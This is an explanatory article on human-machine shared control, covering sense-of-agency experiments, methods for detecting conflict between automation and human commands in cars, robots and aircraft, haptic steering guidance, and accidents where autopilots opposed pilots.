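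In the best-known experiment on the first kind, reported in Wegner and Wheatley's *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), two people shared control of a cursor. The participant and a second person, who secretly worked for the experimenters, rested their fingers on a small board attached to a computer mouse. Together they moved the cursor over a picture of about 50 small objects and stopped it every half-minute or so. Both wore headphones, and the participant occasionally heard words that named objects in the picture. On a few trials, the experimenters told the second person to stop the cursor at a particular object. The participant heard that object's name 30 seconds, five seconds or one second before the stop, or one second after it.

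Participants then rated each stop from 0 (they had allowed it to happen) to 100 (they had intended it). Their ratings for these forced stops averaged about 60 when the word came one or five seconds before the stop, and about 45 when it came much earlier or just after. Wegner and Wheatley concluded that people infer whether they caused an action, and more readily infer that they did when a matching thought comes shortly before it.

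This evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. The difference was only about 15 points, and an average of 60 is close to the middle of the scale, so many participants may have been unsure rather than under a clear illusion. Their hands were on the board throughout, so they could not rule out having contributed to the stop. Participants also rated their intention, which is not quite the same as causing a movement. Someone who was thinking about a swan when the cursor stopped at one could reasonably report some intention without believing that he had stopped it.

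Later experiments used other tasks to test whether people infer control from their prior thoughts. Aarts, Custers and Wegner (2005) had people press a key to stop a square moving rapidly on a screen while a computer moved a second square. The key press did not affect the final position, but participants felt more responsible for it if that position had flashed up briefly beforehand. Wegner, Sparrow and Winerman (2004) had participants watch themselves in a mirror while another person reached forward from behind and made gestures where the participants' own arms would have been. Hearing the instructions for the gestures in advance increased participants' feeling of control over those arms, though it stayed fairly low. Both results support the idea, but neither experiment repeated the shared-mouse task, so they don't establish how large the original effect was.

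Other work suggests that people's sense of control usually matches their actual control more closely than these illusions imply. In *The effects of prediction errors and movement speed on pseudo-haptic sensations* (2026), the experimenters varied each person's share of control over a cursor, and felt agency clearly rose with every increase in that share. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (2026) summarises earlier findings that more help from a robot improves success at a task but lowers the user's sense of control. People can evidently tell when a machine is doing more of the work if they are comparing conditions in an experiment.

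People can fail to notice that a machine is acting when it moves at about the time they would have. *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses* (2025) examined a robotic aid that tightens an artificial hand's grip when an object starts to slip. The aid lowered users' sense of agency overall. The loss was smaller when the aid waited 400 or 500 milliseconds, roughly the users' own reaction time, and grew again with longer delays. A few users did not detect the well-timed assistance and reported high agency, so they may have mistaken the robot's movement for their own.

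The user of an artificial hand may want its help to feel like his own action, because it is helping him hold an object he is already trying to hold. But the feeling that makes the help pleasant also makes it hard to notice. Someone who mistakes a machine's correct actions for his own skill will be less prepared when it acts wrongly or stops helping.

### Partners who do not know that they are linked

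If lack of awareness always caused harm, two people unknowingly connected to each other should perform badly. Several experiments have found the opposite.

In *Physical Collaboration of Human-Human and Human-Robot Teams* (2008), Reed and Peshkin studied pairs who turned a two-handled crank to bring a marker to a target. The partners could sense each other only through the crank. Pairs reached the target faster than people working alone, although the partners considered each other a hindrance. Force recordings showed that one partner did more to start the movement and the other did more to stop it. They had not discussed this division of work, so they must have arrived at it through the crank.

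The researchers then programmed a motor to imitate a human partner's forces. Participants believed they were working with a person, but the division of labour did not develop and they were no faster than when they worked alone.

In *Two Is Better Than One*, Ganesh, Takagi and colleagues (2014) linked the hand movements of two people without letting them know. Each person held the handle of a robotic device and followed a moving target on a screen. On some trials, software generated forces as if a soft spring joined the two handles, so each person's hand gently pulled the other's. Both partners, including the more skilled one, followed the target better while connected, and they improved more than they would have by practising alone. The benefit required a partner who reacted, and a recorded movement did not produce it.

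A better performer can gain from working with a worse one because the two make different mistakes. Takagi, Ganesh and colleagues (2017), in *Physically Interacting Individuals Estimate the Partner's Goal to Enhance Their Movements*, proposed that each person uses the force on the hand to estimate where the partner is trying to go, then combines that estimate with what they see. This model explained the measured improvements better than rival models did. People who worked with a robot running the model improved as much as they did with a human partner. The robot used the person's force to estimate their goal, which may explain why it succeeded where imitating human forces on the crank had not.

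A simplified calculation shows both the benefit and its limit. Suppose that two people estimate the position of the same target, with typical errors of 3 and 4 millimetres, and that their errors are independent. The best weighted average gives the better estimate a weight of 0.64 and the other 0.36, and its typical error is:

combined error = (3 × 4) ÷ √(3² + 4²) = 2.4 mm

Both do better than they would alone, and neither has to know where the extra information came from.

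Now suppose that the second person is following a different target, D millimetres away. The first person's average still gives the partner's estimate a weight of 0.36, so it shifts towards the wrong target by 0.36 × D:

total error = √(2.4² + (0.36·D)²)

At a separation of 5 millimetres the total is 3, so the connection no longer helps him. At 10 millimetres the total is 4.3, and he would do much better alone. The force he doesn't notice is as strong as before and feels the same, but it now carries information about somebody else's goal, which he mistakes for information about his own.

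Real people might give less weight to a partner whose pull kept disagreeing with what they saw, and treat the pull as a disturbance to overcome. If the partner is an autopilot that accumulates error, this resistance only makes both push harder, and someone who does not know about the autopilot will not think to switch it off.

These experiments therefore support only the conclusion that two parties can work well together without awareness if they have the same goal and each responds to the other's force. The tasks were short, mistakes had no consequences, and the experimenters had guaranteed that the goals agreed. On the *Aratere* and the *Manawanui*, by contrast, the autopilot's goal suited the crew only until they needed to turn.

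### How researchers measure awareness

Claims that a person did or didn't know something depend on how researchers found out, and each method can miss part of what matters.

The most direct way to test what an operator has noticed is to stop a simulation without warning, blank the displays and ask questions, such as which mode is active or what the aircraft will do next. Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies how operators keep track of a situation, developed a widely used version of this technique. Researchers can check each answer against the simulator's actual state. But a pause captures only one moment. The stabiliser at Nagoya went to its limit in less than 20 seconds, and a pause a minute earlier or later would have missed this movement. The questions also have to cover whatever the operator has failed to notice. The captain at Nagoya would have correctly answered that go-around mode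 was active without knowing where the stabiliser was.

Asking about the autopilot can also make people check it from then on. Sarter and Woods asked their questions during quiet periods, without stopping the flight. This kept the setting realistic but left out the busy periods, when pilots are most likely to lose track of the automation.

Asking people afterwards what they noticed is easy and does not disturb the task. For *Pupil diameter tracked during motor adaptation in humans*, researchers increased a force on 30 people's hands in small steps and asked only at the end whether they had felt any load. *The effects of awareness of the perturbation during motor adaptation* (2019) uses several questions to grade awareness as none, low or high, which is more informative than a yes or no. People may still forget what they noticed, or reconstruct it from what they have learned since. Accident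 and incident reports may also undercount loss of awareness. Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, cites a review for the FAA in which loss of mode awareness was a factor in only 6% of reports. The reviewers suspected that the figure was low because people find it difficult to report something they were unaware of.

Eye-tracking shows where a person looked and for how long, without relying on memory. A pilot who never looks at a mode indication may still learn of the change from a sound, a moving lever or a colleague, and one who does look may not take it in, like those who stared at a display without noticing that the glide slope had gone. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) tracked the eyes of 20 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots often failed to check the mode indications after a change, and sometimes looked at them without working out what they meant for the aircraft.

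Researchers can also introduce a mode change and see how the person responds. In Sarter and Woods's simulator, the instructor pulled the control column during a climb, which replaced the active mode with control wheel steering, the same function engaged on Eastern 401. The pilot then had to say whether the aircraft would still level off at the selected altitude. This method tests awareness at a moment that matters, but the pilot's actions can be hard to interpret. A pilot may notice the change and do nothing because it seems harmless, or may react to the aircraft's motion without knowing that the mode has changed.

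People who expect something to happen are also more likely to detect it. *Did I do that?* (2019) raises this problem for laboratory tasks. Its participants knew that a disturbance might come, while other studies have reported that people missed much larger ones. In the alarm experiment, a single earlier exposure roughly doubled the detection rate. The first planted event is therefore the most realistic, and each pilot can experience only one first event. Small samples then leave a wide margin of error. If eight of ten pilots in a simulator study miss a conflict, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

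## How can a system detect that its commands and the person's conflict?

A lane-keeping system corrects whatever moves a car away from the middle of its lane, including the driver. Nishimura, Wada and Sugiyama (2015), in *Haptic Shared Control in Steering Operation Based on Cooperative Status*, give a typical formula for the torque that a motor on the steering shaft applies to bring the car back. Leaving out a short smoothing delay, it reads:

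motor torque = K × (L × heading error + sideways error)

K sets the strength of the correction, and L is the look-ahead distance in metres. The part in brackets estimates how far the car will be from the middle of the lane after L metres on its present heading, and the motor steers to reduce that distance.

No term in the formula represents the driver. When she pulls out to overtake, the error grows and the motor resists her as it would resist a gust of wind. Lowering K would only weaken that resistance, to gusts as well as to the driver. To detect the conflict, the system must measure what the driver is doing.

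### Measuring the person's input

On a shared steering shaft, a torque sensor can measure the torque from the driver's hands separately from the motor's. Nishimura and colleagues did this in their driving simulator by placing the sensor between the steering wheel and the shaft.

A robot that a person may touch anywhere along its arm needs another method. Lippi, Gillini and colleagues (2021), in *A Data-Driven Approach for Contact Detection, Classification and Reaction*, estimate the person's input by subtraction:

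person's torque ≈ total outside torque − torque expected from the task

The researchers calculate the total outside force on the arm by comparing its actual motion with the motion its own motors should produce. When the robot wipes a table, the table also pushes on it, so they record five wiping runs without a person and subtract the usual force from the total. The remaining force may come from a person, but it also includes every error in the model, so it is rarely zero even when nobody is touching the robot.

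A ship's autopilot could use the same method to detect the helmsman's steering, but the remainder would also include the effects of wind and current. A sensor on the wheel would be simpler and more reliable.

Where a selector discards the person's command, there is no force to measure, so the system has to compare the two commands before the selector chooses between them. On the *Manawanui*, a simple comparison of the lever's position with the thrusters' angle would have revealed the problem about three minutes before the ship struck the reef. The *Aratere*'s steering system made a similar comparison, but only to decide whether to allow a transfer of control.

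If the person and the system move different effectors, the system must convert both commands into a common quantity, such as their effect on pitch, before it can compare them. At Nagoya, the elevator angle or the stabiliser angle could have been normal by itself, and only the combination showed a conflict.

### Why force alone does not reveal intent

Two people carrying a table can push against each other because they want to go to different places, or because one has stumbled. Rysbek, Oh and Žefran (2023), in *Recognizing Intent in Collaborative Manipulation*, note that force signals alone do not show the cause of a conflict or what each person intends. They therefore combine force with movement. Force multiplied by velocity gives power, which is positive when a person pushes in the direction of travel and negative when their partner is dragging them along.

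Nishimura and colleagues use a similar measure for steering. They multiply each party's torque by the car's sideways velocity and average the result over a short period. The signs of the two averages give four states:

| | Driver's torque acts with the car's movement | Driver's torque acts against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Motor's torque acts with the movement** | Driver leads and the motor agrees | Motor leads, and the driver follows or resists |
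| **Motor's torque acts against it** | Driver leads and the motor opposes her | Something else is moving the car |

The lower left state is the overtaking driver's conflict with the lane-keeping system. The upper right state is ambiguous because the sensor measures the torque between the hands and the wheel, not muscle effort. A relaxed arm has weight and stiffness, so it resists slightly when the wheel moves it. A driver who is letting the motor steer can therefore produce a sensor reading similar to that of a driver who is opposing it.

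Muscle signals might separate these two cases. *Adaptive driver-automation shared steering control via forearm surface electromyography measurement* (2020) describes a simulator in which an armband recorded electrical activity in the driver's forearm muscles. But a nervous driver may grip the wheel hard without trying to turn it.

The method can also miss the slow contests described earlier. Suppose a driver holds the car in the middle of the lane while a motor pulls steadily to the left. The car does not move sideways, so both products are zero. Nishimura and colleagues treat small negative values as agreement to allow for sensor noise, so zero also counts as agreement. Their detector would classify this stalemate as the driver leading with the motor's cooperation. If the driver also fails to notice how hard she is pushing, neither she nor the system detects the conflict.

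In a simulator experiment, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) found that drivers reported feeling less understood by a partly automated car when there was more conflict between the steering torques. This is a correlation, and drivers could feel misunderstood without knowing that a motor is pushing the other way.

### Five sources of conflict

A system that detects opposing commands still has to work out why they differ. In *A hierarchical framework to analyze shared control conflicts between human and machine*, Itoh, Flemisch and Abbink (2016) identify five possible sources of conflict. The examples and signals below apply their list to a car.

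| Source | Example | Signal that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The driver wants to leave at the next exit, while the system is set to stay on the motorway | Her turn signal, or steady torque in one direction |
| Information gathering | The driver sees a pedestrian whom the camera has missed | The direction of her gaze, or disagreement between two sensors |
| Information processing | Both detect a cyclist, but only the driver expects him to turn | Braking earlier than the system's forecast requires |
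| Decision-making | Both predict a collision and choose opposite ways around | Commands in opposite directions |
| Action implementation | Both choose the same way around, but the driver turns later and more sharply | Commands in the same direction with different size or timing |

A sudden pull to the left could come from any of the first four, so a system usually needs several signals to tell them apart. The simulation in *Model-based Evaluation of Driver Control Workloads in Haptic-based Driver Assistance Systems* (2022) covers two types of conflict similar to those in the last two rows. In one, the driver and the system plan different manoeuvres. In the other, both plan to overtake but follow different paths. For each type, the simulation estimates the driver's workload from a quantity called the joint torque, using its peak departure from its normal average and its total over time. Torque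 on the steering column is recorded separately.

Even if a system diagnoses a conflict correctly, it still has to determine whether the conflict is a problem. Itoh and colleagues point out that conflict is undesirable when the person is right, because the machine's resistance is a nuisance and worsens performance, but desirable when the machine is right, because the resistance can warn the person or prevent a mistake.

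A system can detect that its commands oppose the pilot's, but it cannot tell from the commands alone which of them is wrong. The column switch that Boeing bypassed for MCAS detected such conflicts and always gave the pilot priority, which is the wrong choice when the pilot is pulling up towards a stall. On the Lion Air flight, the commands opposed each other in the same way, but the machine was wrong. The useful evidence was the disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors.

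A machine can also estimate its own chance of being wrong. Owan, Garbini and Devasia (2015), in *Uncertainty-based Arbitration of Human-Machine Shared Control*, do this for a robot putting a peg into a hole whose exact position is uncertain. The robot's share of control falls as its estimated chance of failure rises, whether or not the operator disagrees. This works only for errors the designers anticipated. MCAS did not estimate the chance that its sensor was wrong.

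### An index of conflict

In *From Shared Control to Symbiosis*, Varga, Ianniello and colleagues (2026) propose measuring conflict with a single number, which the machine then uses to change its goal. Their model represents the person and the machine as two controllers, each pushing towards its own target. The person's command, u_h, and the machine's command, u_a, are vectors, so each has a direction and a length, with the length written as |u|.

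The first part of the index measures directional opposition:

opposition = ½ × (1 − (u_h · u_a) / (|u_h| × |u_a| + ε))

The dot product u_h · u_a is positive when the angle between the commands is less than 90° and negative when it is more. Opposition is close to 0 for commands in the same direction, ½ for perpendicular ones and 1 for opposite ones. The small constant ε prevents division by zero.

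The second part measures effort mismatch, the difference in size:

mismatch = | |u_h| − |u_a| | / (|u_h| + |u_a| + ε)

The mismatch is 0 when both push equally hard and close to 1 when only one is pushing. Suppose the person's command is (3, 0) and the machine's is (−1, 0), so they push in opposite directions with strengths of 3 and 1. The dot product is −3 and the product of the lengths is 3, so the opposition is ½ × (1 + 1) = 1. The mismatch is (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. The constant ε changes both results very slightly.

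When both commands are tiny, their directions may be mostly noise. Varga and colleagues therefore multiply opposition by a factor that depends on the total effort, E = |u_h|² + |u_a|²:

gated opposition = opposition × E / (E + δ)

With δ at 0.01, this factor is almost 1 for ordinary commands and falls to 0 when neither party acts. The model then combines everything into a score s and converts the score into the conflict index c:

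s = 1/(E + ε) + 4 × gated opposition + 4 × mismatch
c = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

The two weights of 4 are the values used in the simulation. Finally, at each step, the machine moves its goal r_a towards the person's goal r_h by a fraction λ:

λ = 0.02 × c
new r_a = (1 − λ) × r_a + λ × r_h

In the example, s is 6.08 and c is 0.998, so the machine gives up about 2% of the distance between the goals in each 0.025-second step.

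Varga and colleagues tested the model in a computer simulation of a point moving across a plane. The person's goal was at (5, 0) and the machine's at (5, 0.6), and the program averaged their commands equally. When the machine's goal stayed fixed, the conflict persisted. By calculation from the published gains, the point comes to rest about 0.25 from the person's goal, while the person and the machine push in opposite directions with a strength of about 1.8 each. A measure based on movement would miss this kind of stalemate, but the opposition term detects it. When the machine could yield, its goal moved to the person's and both commands died away.

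The formula as printed has a flaw, however. None of the terms in s can be negative, so c can never fall below 0.5. The first term also grows as effort falls. Calculating the index for a few simple cases shows the effect:

| Situation | Person | Machine | Conflict index |
|---|---|---|---|
| They push in opposite directions | (3, 0) | (−1, 0) | 0.998 |
| They push identically | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | 0.51 |
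| Only the person acts | (3, 0) | (0, 0) | 0.998 |
| Neither acts | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 1.00 |

Varga and colleagues say they included the effort term to reduce the influence of noisy disagreement when both commands are small. As printed, the term instead raises the index to its maximum when neither the person nor the system is acting. The researchers also report that the index fell to zero once the goals had converged and the commands had faded, which the printed formula cannot produce. The simulation may have used a different version of the formula.

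Subtracting a constant from the score and using effort only as a multiplier would bring the index closer to their description. With 4 subtracted, the index would be about 0.02 when neither acts and 0.88 in the worked example. The third row would still be a problem. A person who steers while the machine does nothing gets the same score as a person the machine is opposing, because the mismatch term counts any difference in effort as a sign of conflict.

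The flaw also weakens the simulation as evidence. Because c is always between 0.5 and 1, the machine's goal moves 1% to 2% of the remaining distance toward the person's goal at every step, or roughly a third to a half of it each second, even when the two parties agree perfectly. The machine's goal would therefore reach the person's within several seconds even if the index measured nothing.

The machine can detect the conflict only because the model gives it the person's goal. Varga and colleagues state this assumption and suggest that an interface could supply the goal or the machine could estimate it. They plan to test the model with people. But on the *Aratere*, a large part of the problem was that the machine had no information about where the crew wanted to go. A machine with this information can compare the two goals without first looking for conflict in the commands.

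### Estimating where the person wants to go

Rysbek and colleagues tried to work out people's goals from their movements. Pairs of people carried a 2.1-kilogram wooden tray towards one of three places, 2.4 metres away and 40° apart. The experimenters privately told each person to reach a particular place, to favour one but give it up if needed, or only to follow. The partners could not speak or signal to each other, so they had to settle the direction through the tray.

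The researchers trained software to estimate each person's goal from force and velocity over a short window of time. They scored it with a measure called F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when the software names the wrong goal and when it misses the right one. A longer window made the estimate more accurate but slower:

| Length of window | F1 score | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.71 | 0.23 s |
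| 0.2 s | 0.74 | 0.25 s |
| 0.3 s | 0.77 | 0.27 s |
| 0.4 s | 0.78 | 0.35 s |

The last step raised the score by only 0.01 but added 0.08 seconds to the delay, so the researchers preferred 0.3 seconds. The score dropped to 0.73 when the software used only the signals from one person's own side. The software confused the middle goal most often, partly because people faced it at the start and first pushed toward it whatever their goal was.

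These scores treat each brief window separately. When the software took a majority vote over successive windows, it identified the person's goal in about 94% of the test cases, though this added some further delay. Most of the remaining errors came from wrong labels in the data, but in two cases the conflict was so strong that it distorted the direction of the force. Rysbek and colleagues say that human partners have the same difficulty, because they can feel the opposition but can't tell where the other person wants to go. Intent may therefore be hardest to estimate when the conflict is most severe.

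The data came from pairs of people, who may push differently against a robot. The software also estimated only which direction a person wanted, not how much they wanted it, and used only the first exchange of pushes. *Proactive Robot Control for Collaborative Manipulation Using Human Intent* (2023) went further and tested a controller on a real robot arm working with people. It reports that the robot recognised their input and resolved conflicts.

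A machine can also respond usefully to conflict without identifying the goal. In *Resolving conflicts during human-robot co-manipulation*, Al-Saadi, Hamad and colleagues (2023) trained software only to distinguish harmonious from conflicting interaction. When it detected a conflict, the robot stopped leading and followed the person. People used less force and effort with this robot than with one that always followed, or one that took the initiative but could not resolve conflicts. This supports using a simple detector when the person can safely take the lead, but such a detector offers little help when the machine may be right.

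### Errors and delay

Published accuracy figures are often measured on the same people who supplied the training data. Lippi and colleagues tested their robot with one such person and four newcomers. The software first had to detect whether someone was touching the robot. When someone was, it had to distinguish a deliberate push, to which the robot should give way, from an accidental collision, after which it should move clear.

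| Task | Wrong for the training user | Wrong for new users |
|---|---|---|
| Detect contact | 6.3% | 11.3% |
| Tell deliberate from accidental contact | 10.7% | 18.4% |

For a newcomer, the software misclassified the purpose of the contact in nearly one in five readings. It took a reading every 0.02 seconds and needed several to respond correctly, so some of these errors were only delays. In one demonstration, it recognised a deliberate push in less than a second.

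The delay may also depend on the person. *A Distributed Multi-Modal Sensing Approach for Human Activity Recognition* (2026) combined touch and motion sensors and reached an F1 score of 0.956 on recorded data. Live use had a noticeable delay, but it included the time people took to react and reach the moving robot, so it doesn't show how slow the software was. Nishimura and colleagues give no error rates. In their simulator, the detected state changed as the car began to move sideways, and the motor's resistance fell a few seconds later. They tested only five young men in each of two scenarios and did not examine how sensor noise would affect the detector.

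An example shows why designers accept delay. Suppose a car measures opposing torque ten times a second. In ordinary driving, the readings vary randomly around 0, with a typical size (standard deviation) of 1 newton metre. A real conflict adds 2 newton metres to each reading. The system averages a group of readings and signals a conflict if the average is above 1 newton metre.

| Readings averaged | Time needed | Conflicts missed per group | False alarms |
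|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 s | 16% | 5,700 an hour |
| 4 | 0.4 s | 2.3% | 200 an hour |
| 9 | 0.9 s | 0.1% | 5 an hour |
| 16 | 1.6 s | 0.003% | 1 in 14 hours |

Averaging more readings cancels more of the noise. Raising the threshold also reduces false alarms, but it makes the system miss more conflicts. With four readings and a threshold of 1.5, false alarms fall from 200 to 12 an hour, but the system misses 16% of conflicts in each group instead of 2.3%. Real steering is less favourable than this example because successive readings are not independent. On a long bend, for instance, the driver may push the same way for several seconds, and averaging cannot remove the effect of that push.

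A system that acts on each reading can also switch control back and forth. Owan and colleagues saw control alternate rapidly between the operator and the robot near the hole when the two gave very different commands. They stopped this by smoothing the changes with a time constant of 0.08 seconds, chosen to be slightly faster than a human reflex.

The acceptable delay depends on how quickly the situation gets worse. In the emergency steering experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, obstacles appeared about a second ahead, so a detector that needed 1.6 seconds would have been too slow. At Nagoya, the stabiliser took about 17 seconds to reach its limit, so a detector could have taken several seconds and still signalled the conflict while the stabiliser had most of its travel left.

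Aircraft designers have long used a simpler detector, a limit on the force a pilot can apply before the autopilot disengages. A low limit, like the one on Eastern 401, lets an accidental nudge release part of the automatic control. Airbus's limit of 15 kilograms makes this less likely, but the autopilot could still trim against a pilot who pushes steadily with 10 kilograms.

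## What can a control show a person, or let them feel?

A pilot needs to find out that they are pushing against an autopilot well before they push hard enough to disconnect it. A display can name the active mode, a control can move when the autopilot moves the effector, or the control can press back against the pilot's hand. These cues give different information, and people have missed each of them.

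### Mode displays

On a modern airliner, a strip along the top of the main flight display shows the active modes as short labels. When a mode changes, a box appears around the new label for about ten seconds. The display updates almost immediately, and together with the selected targets it can show what the automation is set to do, such as hold 2,000 feet. A moving lever or a force can't show this as precisely. But the label informs only pilots who look at it and know what it implies. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens tracked the eyes of 747 pilots and found that they often did neither.

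A mode label also does not show how hard the machine is working. The aircraft at Nagoya was in go-around mode throughout the struggle, so the label could not have shown that the stabiliser was moving to its limit. The trim wheels did show this, because they turned with the stabiliser.

### Thrust levers that move, and levers that stay put

On most Boeing airliners, a motor moves the thrust levers whenever the autothrottle changes the thrust. A pilot with a hand on the levers feels the change begin before the engines respond, and the levers' position shows roughly how much thrust the autothrottle has commanded. On the Airbus A320 and the larger models that followed it, the levers normally stay in one notch while the automatic system varies the thrust between idle and a limit set by that notch. The levers show the pilots only this limit, so to learn how much thrust the system is using, they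 have to read the engine displays or notice a change in sound or speed. On the A320 that crashed at Bangalore, the engines could therefore go to idle without any lever moving.

Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800, crashed while approaching Amsterdam on 25 February 2009, even though its autothrottle moved the thrust levers. According to the Dutch Safety Board's 2010 report, a faulty altimeter reading indicated that the aircraft was already at the runway, so the autothrottle pulled the levers back to idle, as it does just before touchdown. The mode display read "RETARD". The crew expected idle thrust at that point because the aircraft was above the glide path and they needed to slow down and descend. The levers then stayed at idle for about 100 seconds while the speed fell too low. A moving lever attracts attention, but once it has stopped, someone has to look at it and realise that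 it should have moved again.

When the stall warning began, the first officer pushed the levers forward. The captain took over the controls, and the autothrottle, still on, pulled the levers back to idle. The crew selected full thrust nine seconds after the warning began. The aircraft crashed short of the runway, killing nine people.

### Linked columns and independent sidesticks

The same choice arises for the controls that steer an aircraft. Boeing links the captain's and first officer's columns, so each pilot can see and feel what the other is doing, and the columns also move when the autopilot flies. Airbus's sidesticks are small and spring-centred. They stay centred while the autopilot is flying, and moving one does not move the other. If both pilots move their sticks, the flight computers add the two commands, up to the maximum possible from one stick. Two equal and opposite commands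 cancel out, and neither pilot feels anything unusual.

Airbus compensates with a warning. When both sticks are away from neutral, lights flash in front of the pilots and a recorded voice announces "dual input". The pilots then know that they are both commanding the aircraft, but not which way the other is pushing. A busy crew can also fail to hear the alarm.

France's accident investigation bureau examined this arrangement after the loss of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 that stalled over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. In its 2012 final report, the bureau noted that one pilot cannot easily observe the other's sidestick inputs. Less than a minute before impact, the pilot who had been flying told the others that he had been holding full nose-up for some time. With linked columns, the column in front of the other pilot would also have been pulled back for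 most of that time. It is impossible to know whether this would have changed the outcome, since the crew also failed to act on a stall warning that sounded repeatedly.

Linked controls also have a limit, because a pilot can feel the load on a control only while holding it. The columns at Nagoya moved together, but only the first officer had his hands on one for most of the approach, so only he felt the abnormal load. Some newer aircraft, such as the Gulfstream G500 business jet, link their sidesticks with motors instead of a mechanical connection. The motors make each stick reproduce the movements of the other stick and of the autopilot, but a pilot still has to hold or watch the stick to notice them.

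### How a steering wheel pushes back

Haptic shared control uses the motor on the control to move the effector and inform the person at the same time. Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control*, divide the machine's part into two steps. In a car, the machine first works out the steering angle it would choose, for example by picking a point on the road ahead and calculating how far to turn the wheel to reach it. It then converts the difference between that angle and the wheel's actual angle into a torque:

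motor torque = K × (machine's angle − actual angle)

The motor acts like a spring connecting the wheel to the machine's target angle, and K is the stiffness of that spring. The driver steers alone when K is zero, and the car steers itself when K is so high that she cannot turn the wheel against the motor. K can also take any value in between, and Abbink and his co-authors call its value the level of haptic authority.

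Griffiths and Gillespie (2005), in *Sharing Control Between Human and Automation Using Haptic Interface*, used a weak spring with a stiffness of 1.2 newton metres per radian (about 57 degrees). If a driver held the wheel 30 degrees from the machine's angle, the motor resisted with 0.63 newton metres, which on an ordinary steering wheel feels like a weight of about 340 grams hanging from the rim. They capped the torque at 0.82 newton metres, so the resistance stopped growing beyond 39 degrees.

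The driver's arms behave like a second spring, which gets stiffer as she tenses them. If the forces from the road are small, the wheel settles where the two springs balance:

wheel angle = (K_d × driver's angle + K × machine's angle) ÷ (K_d + K)

K_d is the stiffness of her arms. Suppose she wants to turn the wheel 20 degrees to avoid a pothole and the machine's angle is zero. The arm stiffnesses below are invented, and K is 1.2.

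| Driver's arms | K_d | Wheel angle | Torque from the motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | 0.4 | 5° | 0.10 Nm |
| Normal | 3.6 | 15° | 0.31 Nm |
| Tense | 10.8 | 18° | 0.38 Nm |

The result has the same form as linear blending, with stiffnesses as the weights. But here the driver sets her own weight by stiffening or relaxing her arms, and she can feel how far the machine's angle is from hers. If 15 degrees is not enough, she sees the car turning too little and either stiffens her arms or aims for a larger angle.

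The driver can feel the torque as soon as the two angles differ, without looking away from the road. It also acts directly on her muscles, before she has thought about it. Abbink and colleagues describe an experiment on avoiding sudden obstacles in which drivers responded at least a tenth of a second sooner with this kind of guidance than without it.

Torque on the steering wheel can show a driver which way the machine would steer and how strongly, but not why. De Winter and colleagues point out that a driver who is following the machine's path, or holding the wheel loosely, may feel no torque, so she can't tell from the wheel alone whether the system is on. Volvo's Pilot Assist, which adds steering torque in this way, therefore also needs lights to show its status and warnings to keep drivers' hands on the wheel.

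Designers can vary the wheel's stiffness to give the driver more information. In a system built at Delft University of Technology, the wheel became stiffer as the car approached the edge of its lane, so the driver could feel the danger growing. Another Delft design made the wheel less stiff around the angle that would steer into an obstacle. In an emergency the stiffness there could become negative, so that the wheel tended to turn away from that angle and the driver had to push to keep heading for the obstacle. The driver could choose which side to pass on, and the motor then helped steer that way.

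Not every force on a control works as guidance. Abbink and colleagues describe an experimental aircraft stick on which the pilot felt the autopilot's commands as disturbances. He accepted them by holding the stick centred and added his own by moving it off centre. They argue that this makes it hard to know when and how to disagree, because the stick's position no longer matches the command the aircraft receives.

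### Better lane-keeping, more collisions

Griffiths and Gillespie tested their weak spring with 11 people aged 20 to 63 in a simple driving simulator. Each person steered with one hand along a winding road at 24 km/h, trying to stay on the centre line. Thirty obstacles stood on that line. The machine could not detect them, and the participants knew that they alone were responsible for avoiding them.

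Participants drove with and without guidance in each of three conditions. In the first, they only drove. In the second, the screen was blank unless they pressed a key, which showed the road for one second. In the third, they also had to identify which of three loudspeakers had played a tone.

| Condition | Change in distance from centre line | Obstacles hit without guidance | Obstacles hit with guidance |
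|---|---|---|---|
| Driving only | 30% lower | 0.57% | 2.8% |
| Brief views of the road | 41% lower | 1.8% | 6.4% |
| Locating tones | 38% lower | 3.4% | 4.3% |

With guidance, drivers also requested 29% fewer views and responded to the tones 18 milliseconds sooner. But they hit more obstacles in every condition, although the last difference was small enough to be due to chance. Griffiths and Gillespie consider this a natural drawback of a system that keeps returning the car to a line with obstacles on it. Yet the drivers could see the obstacles, knew that the machine could not detect them, felt the bad guidance, and could easily overpower the motor, and they still sometimes turned too late or too little.

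Later work in Delft used guidance that steered more like a person, for example by cutting corners slightly. In the best-known of these experiments, reported in *Sharing control with haptics* (Mulder, Abbink and Boer, 2012), drivers kept to their lane better with guidance than without it. According to de Winter and colleagues, drivers with guidance also did better than the guidance alone, which kept the car on the road when they let go of the wheel. But the guidance was deliberately too weak to steer well by itself, so this comparison doesn't show that a person improves on a fully capable automatic system.

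The literature review in *Buzz Buzz* (2026) adds that the drivers did this with less steering activity. It also cites an experiment by Mulder and Abbink on correct and faulty guidance, in which drivers had 1.4 seconds to avoid an obstacle. They hit it in 15.2% of cases with guidance and 21.2% without.

### When one of the two misses an obstacle

These experiments mostly compared guidance with driving unaided. *Who's the Boss?*, by Bhardwaj and colleagues, compared guidance, in the form of haptic shared control, with two ways of taking turns. Eleven people drove a simulated vehicle at 36 km/h past ten obstacles per run. The driver could not see two of the obstacles, and the automation could not detect two others, so the driver or the automation could always have avoided a collision. With haptic shared control, both acted on the wheel throughout. With the first way of taking turns, an autopilot,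 the driver pressed a button to take over and pressed it again to hand back control. With the second, the driver steered, and the automation took over if it predicted a collision.

| Who could detect the obstacle | Haptic shared control | Autopilot with button | Automation takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 of 198 hit | 5 of 198 | 3 of 198 |
| Automation only | 3 of 66 | 4 of 66 | 19 of 66 |
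| Driver only | 2 of 66 | 1 of 66 | 0 of 66 |

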